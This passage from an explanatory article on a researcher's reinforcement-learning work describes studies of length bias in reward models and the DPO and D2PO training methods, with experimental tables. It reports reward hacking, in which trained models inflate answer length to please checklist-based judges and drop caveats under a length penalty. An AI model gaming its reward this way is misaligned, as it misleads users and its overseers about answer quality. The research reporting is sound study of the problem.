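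Liu and colleagues found the same division in several public versions of PPO, including TRL, the software library Singhal's team used. The division may have contributed to the 2023 results, though neither paper tests this. It is unlikely to be the main cause, because the harmlessness reward left length unchanged and the balanced Stack model made answers shorter.

Replacing the reward model with a checklist does not solve the problem either. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions by having another model check each answer against a list of criteria. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something. During training, answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Judges using the checklist preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it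 preferred the original on 78.4%. The paper presents the link between these criteria and the added length as a correlation.

Remedies can also have side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted a fixed amount of reward for each token while training a three-billion-parameter model. The average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed without the penalty. One likely reason is that caveats add length, so a model penalized for length drops them. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published remedies for biased rewards and found that none had enough reported evidence to rule out this kind of substitution.

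*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Ordinary GRPO with a reward model doubled the length of one model's answers, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that rescales the rewards added only seven tokens and raised the model's score on a chat benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8. That score alone doesn't show whether the model became overconfident.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares a fixed reward with one that the researchers kept refitting as the policy changed. With the fixed reward, answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. With the refitted reward, they grew only from 553 to 648, even though length was still one of its features.

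## What did he work on after the length study?

The reward models in the length study were trained once and stayed fixed while the policy changed. Singhal's next paper, D2PO, examines what happens to a reward model in that situation and proposes updating it with a small number of new labels during training. The name stands for discriminator-guided DPO. A discriminator is any model that judges answers, and here it is usually a reward model. Singhal and four co-authors released the paper in May 2024 and presented it at COLM that year.

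### Why a reward model goes out of date

Developers usually collect preference pairs on answers from the SFT model. Suppose the task is to use as many words as possible from a list of 30, and the SFT model typically uses three or four. A reward model trained on those answers learns to distinguish answers that use three of the words from answers that use five. If training works, the policy will soon write answers that use 12 or 15, unlike any in the reward model's training data.

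To measure the effect, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on 50,000 preferences each and kept them fixed while the policies learned. During training, they drew pairs of new answers from the current policy and checked how often the reward model picked the truly better one, excluding ties. Accuracy fell on most tasks. At some points it was about 50%, no better than chance, so the labels were nearly useless for guiding the policy.

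Accuracy may also have dropped because the pairs became harder, since an improving policy may give two good answers with little difference between them. But outdated training must explain at least part of the decline. Reward models that kept receiving new labels stayed well above chance on the policy's new answers, and some became more accurate over time, while the original reward model generally did worse on the same answers.

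### How DPO works

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For each pair, it makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, both relative to the SFT model.

The method follows from the objective that PPO maximizes, the reward minus a KL penalty. That objective has an exact solution. The best possible policy takes the SFT model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{R/\lambda}$, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. This also works in reverse: given a policy and the SFT model, one can calculate which rewards would make that policy the best one. For two answers A and B to a prompt $x$, the implied gap in reward is:

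$$R(x,A) - R(x,B) = \lambda\left(\ln\frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(A \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(B \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO puts this gap into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the policy to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Suppose a person preferred answer A about the coffee stain, and training has so far made A four times as probable as it was and B half as probable. With $\lambda$ at 0.05, the value in the D2PO experiments, the implied gap is 0.05 × ln 8, or about 0.10. This gives only a 53% chance of choosing A, so training continues to raise A's probability relative to B's.

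DPO is simpler than PPO and needs no new answers during training, but it therefore learns only from old ones. If all the labeled answers are about 100 tokens long, the labels provide little evidence about which of two 250-token answers is better. Many different policies can fit the labels equally well, and the choice of algorithm may determine which one a developer gets.

One fix is to generate new answers from the policy throughout training, use a fixed reward model to label them, and apply DPO to the results. Singhal and colleagues call such methods online preference optimization, referred to below as "online DPO". The reward model is not updated as the policy's answers change.

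### What D2PO adds

D2PO keeps the reward model up to date as well. It uses two kinds of labels. Gold labels come from a trusted source, such as human annotators, and are expensive. Silver labels come from the reward model and cost only computing time. After some initial training of both models on gold labels, the method repeats these steps:

1. The policy writes two answers to a prompt.
2. The reward model scores both, and the higher score decides the silver label.
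3. A DPO update moves the policy toward the preferred answer.
4. At regular intervals, the developer buys gold labels for a few of the recent pairs. These labels update the reward model and then the policy.

In step 4, the developer can choose the pairs whose two scores are closest, since the reward model's preference is least certain for those. Picking pairs at random generally worked about as well.

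Singhal and colleagues base the method on the argument that, when labels are scarce, a reward model can learn to recognize a better answer sooner than a policy can learn to produce one. A few gold labels could then improve the reward model enough to make thousands of silver labels useful.

The reward model never trains on silver labels. If it did, its mistakes could feed back into its training. The team tested a similar setup by removing the separate reward model and using the policy's implied rewards to label its own answers. Training failed to converge on two of four tasks and went poorly on a third. On the fourth, it did better than the versions with a separate discriminator. That task's reward is a difference between log probabilities, much like the rewards implied by DPO, which may be why the policy could judge its own answers there.

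The form of the separate discriminator mattered less. A second language model trained with DPO on only the gold labels did about as well as an ordinary reward model.

### Tests with a known reward

For four of the tasks, the team defined the true reward by a formula, so they could measure exactly how well each method did. The table shows what each task rewards and how many labels D2PO used during training. Each run also started with 1,600 gold labels.

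| Task | What earns reward | Gold labels | Silver labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word Collector | Using any of 30 common words in a 50-word answer, one point each | 4,000 | 64,000 |
| Unique Nouns | Using many different nouns in 50 tokens | 1,000 | 16,000 |
| Contrastive Distillation | Text that a larger model finds more probable than a smaller one does | 2,000 | 64,000 |
| Math Expressions | Matching the correct step-by-step solution to an arithmetic problem | 2,000 | 32,000 |

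In the math task, a policy loses a point for each character that would have to change to make its solution correct. If it works out ((3 + 4) * 2) as (7 * 2) and then 15, its reward is −1, because one digit is wrong.

Before testing D2PO, the team compared three existing methods, giving each 50,000 gold labels at the start and none later. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Word Collector | Unique Nouns | Contrastive Distillation | Math Expressions |
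|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.9 | 12 | 0.08 | −17.1 |
| PPO, fixed reward model | 6.7 | 24.9 | −0.20 | −13.2 |
| Online DPO, fixed reward model | 7.8 | 33.2 | 0.22 | −3.5 |

Online DPO did best on all four tasks. It uses the same training formula as ordinary DPO, so its advantage comes from learning from the policy's own new answers. PPO also learns from new answers, but it did worse than ordinary DPO on two tasks. The team found DPO updates more stable and used them in the rest of the experiments.

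In the main comparison, the team used the same total number of gold labels for every method. For ordinary DPO and online DPO with a fixed reward model, all the labels were supplied at the start. For D2PO and a gold-only version of online DPO, which had no reward model, most were added during training, except on Unique Nouns, where the initial 1,600 made up most of the total. The team averaged the results over three runs.

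The two methods that received labels during training did much better than the two that did not. Singhal and colleagues report that those two also beat the methods in the table above, which had many times more labels. So, at least on these tasks, the timing of labels can matter more than the number.

D2PO's advantage over the gold-only method was less consistent. It reached a higher final reward on Contrastive Distillation and Word Collector, and on Word Collector it needed only about 100 gold labels to reach a level that took the gold-only method 300. It reached the maximum sooner on Unique Nouns. It had no clear advantage on the math task.

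The threefold saving on Word Collector excludes the 1,600 labels that both methods started with. With those included, the totals are 1,700 and 1,900 labels, a saving of about 11%. Singhal and colleagues report that the starting data did not affect how D2PO compared with the other methods, so the larger saving may hold with fewer initial labels.

D2PO also updates the policy far more often than the gold-only method, because silver labels are plentiful. The team partly compensated by letting the gold-only method train on each batch of labels four times. But extra updates alone cannot explain D2PO's results, because online DPO with a fixed reward model had 64,000 silver labels on every task, at least as many as D2PO, and still did much worse.

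These experiments used small models, with 125 million parameters for three tasks and 1.3 billion for math. The gold labels were also unusually clean because they came from a formula, which is always consistent, while people disagree and make mistakes. A reward model might need many more human labels to stay accurate.

### The chat test

The more realistic test used a larger model, Llama-2-7B, and prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of chat prompts and answers with ratings from GPT-4. No formula defines a good chat answer, so the team used two models, rather than human annotators, as substitutes for the true reward. In one setting, GPT-4 provided 500 gold labels during training by rating answers from 1 to 5, at a cost of $60 per run. In the other, Eurus, then the top-ranked reward model on the RewardBench benchmark, provided up to 3,000.

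D2PO achieved higher rewards than the alternatives within these budgets. Singhal and colleagues call this initial evidence that the method could help in practice. With Eurus, updating the reward model improved its accuracy less than on the simpler tasks, and mainly early in training.

A high reward from GPT-4 or Eurus shows that the policy learned to produce answers that the source of its labels scores highly. As a separate check, the team used length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and a correction removes the advantage of longer answers. The table gives each model's win rate, as reported by Singhal and colleagues.

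| Training method | Source of gold labels during training | Win rate | Change from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 7.34% | – |
| Online DPO, fixed reward model | None | 8.10% | +0.76 |
| Online DPO, gold labels only | GPT-4 | 6.37% | −0.97 |
| D2PO | GPT-4 | 8.26% | +0.92 |
| Online DPO, gold labels only | Eurus | 10.43% | +3.09 |
| D2PO | Eurus | 6.34% | −1.00 |

D2PO beat the gold-only method with labels from GPT-4 but scored about four points below it with labels from Eurus. Singhal and his coauthors acknowledge that there is no consistent pattern, but say performance "at least does not degrade". The results do not support that claim as written, because two of the five trained models, including one of the two trained with D2PO, scored about a point below the starting model. AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts and the table gives no margins of error, so both these drops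 and the small gains could be due to chance.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that Eurus and the benchmark may reward different things. That could explain why D2PO's higher reward did not carry over to the benchmark, but the best model in the table also learned from Eurus. How the team chose which version of each model to test may have contributed. For online DPO they chose the version with the highest reward, while for D2PO they used the reward model's own scores, which they had found to track the true reward well.

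The case for D2PO is therefore much stronger on the simple tasks than in chat. The paper's evidence that fixed reward models become unreliable does not depend on how well D2PO performs.

### Two group papers

Singhal also contributed to two larger projects in Durrett's group. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, Zayne Sprague and colleagues studied chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering. They analyzed results from more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. CoT helped mostly with math and logic, and much less with other tasks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, answering directly was almost as accurate unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Much of the benefit came from carrying out calculations and other symbolic steps more reliably,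 but models did even better when they passed those steps to a dedicated solver. The group concluded that developers could save computation by using CoT selectively. The study was about prompting, so its results may not apply to newer models trained specifically to reason at length.

For *ChartMuseum*, the chart-reading test from May 2025, Liyan Tang and colleagues collected 1,162 expert-written questions about real charts from 184 sources. People answered 93% correctly. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 63.0%, and the best open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 38.5%. Models had the most trouble with questions that depend on visual comparison, such as judging which of two unlabeled lines rises faster. They scored 35% to 55% lower on these than on questions they could answer mainly by reasoning about text.

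### Research at Berkeley

As of January 19, 2026, dblp listed no papers by Singhal with Sewon Min or Jacob Steinhardt, the two advisers he named for his PhD. If he started in autumn 2025, he would have had only a few months to produce one, and new papers can take time to appear in the database.

Singhal describes an interest in training data on his website, which is the best available clue to his plans. D2PO had already touched on the subject. On all four simple tasks, policies trained with the same DPO formula earned more reward when they learned from their own new answers than from a fixed set.
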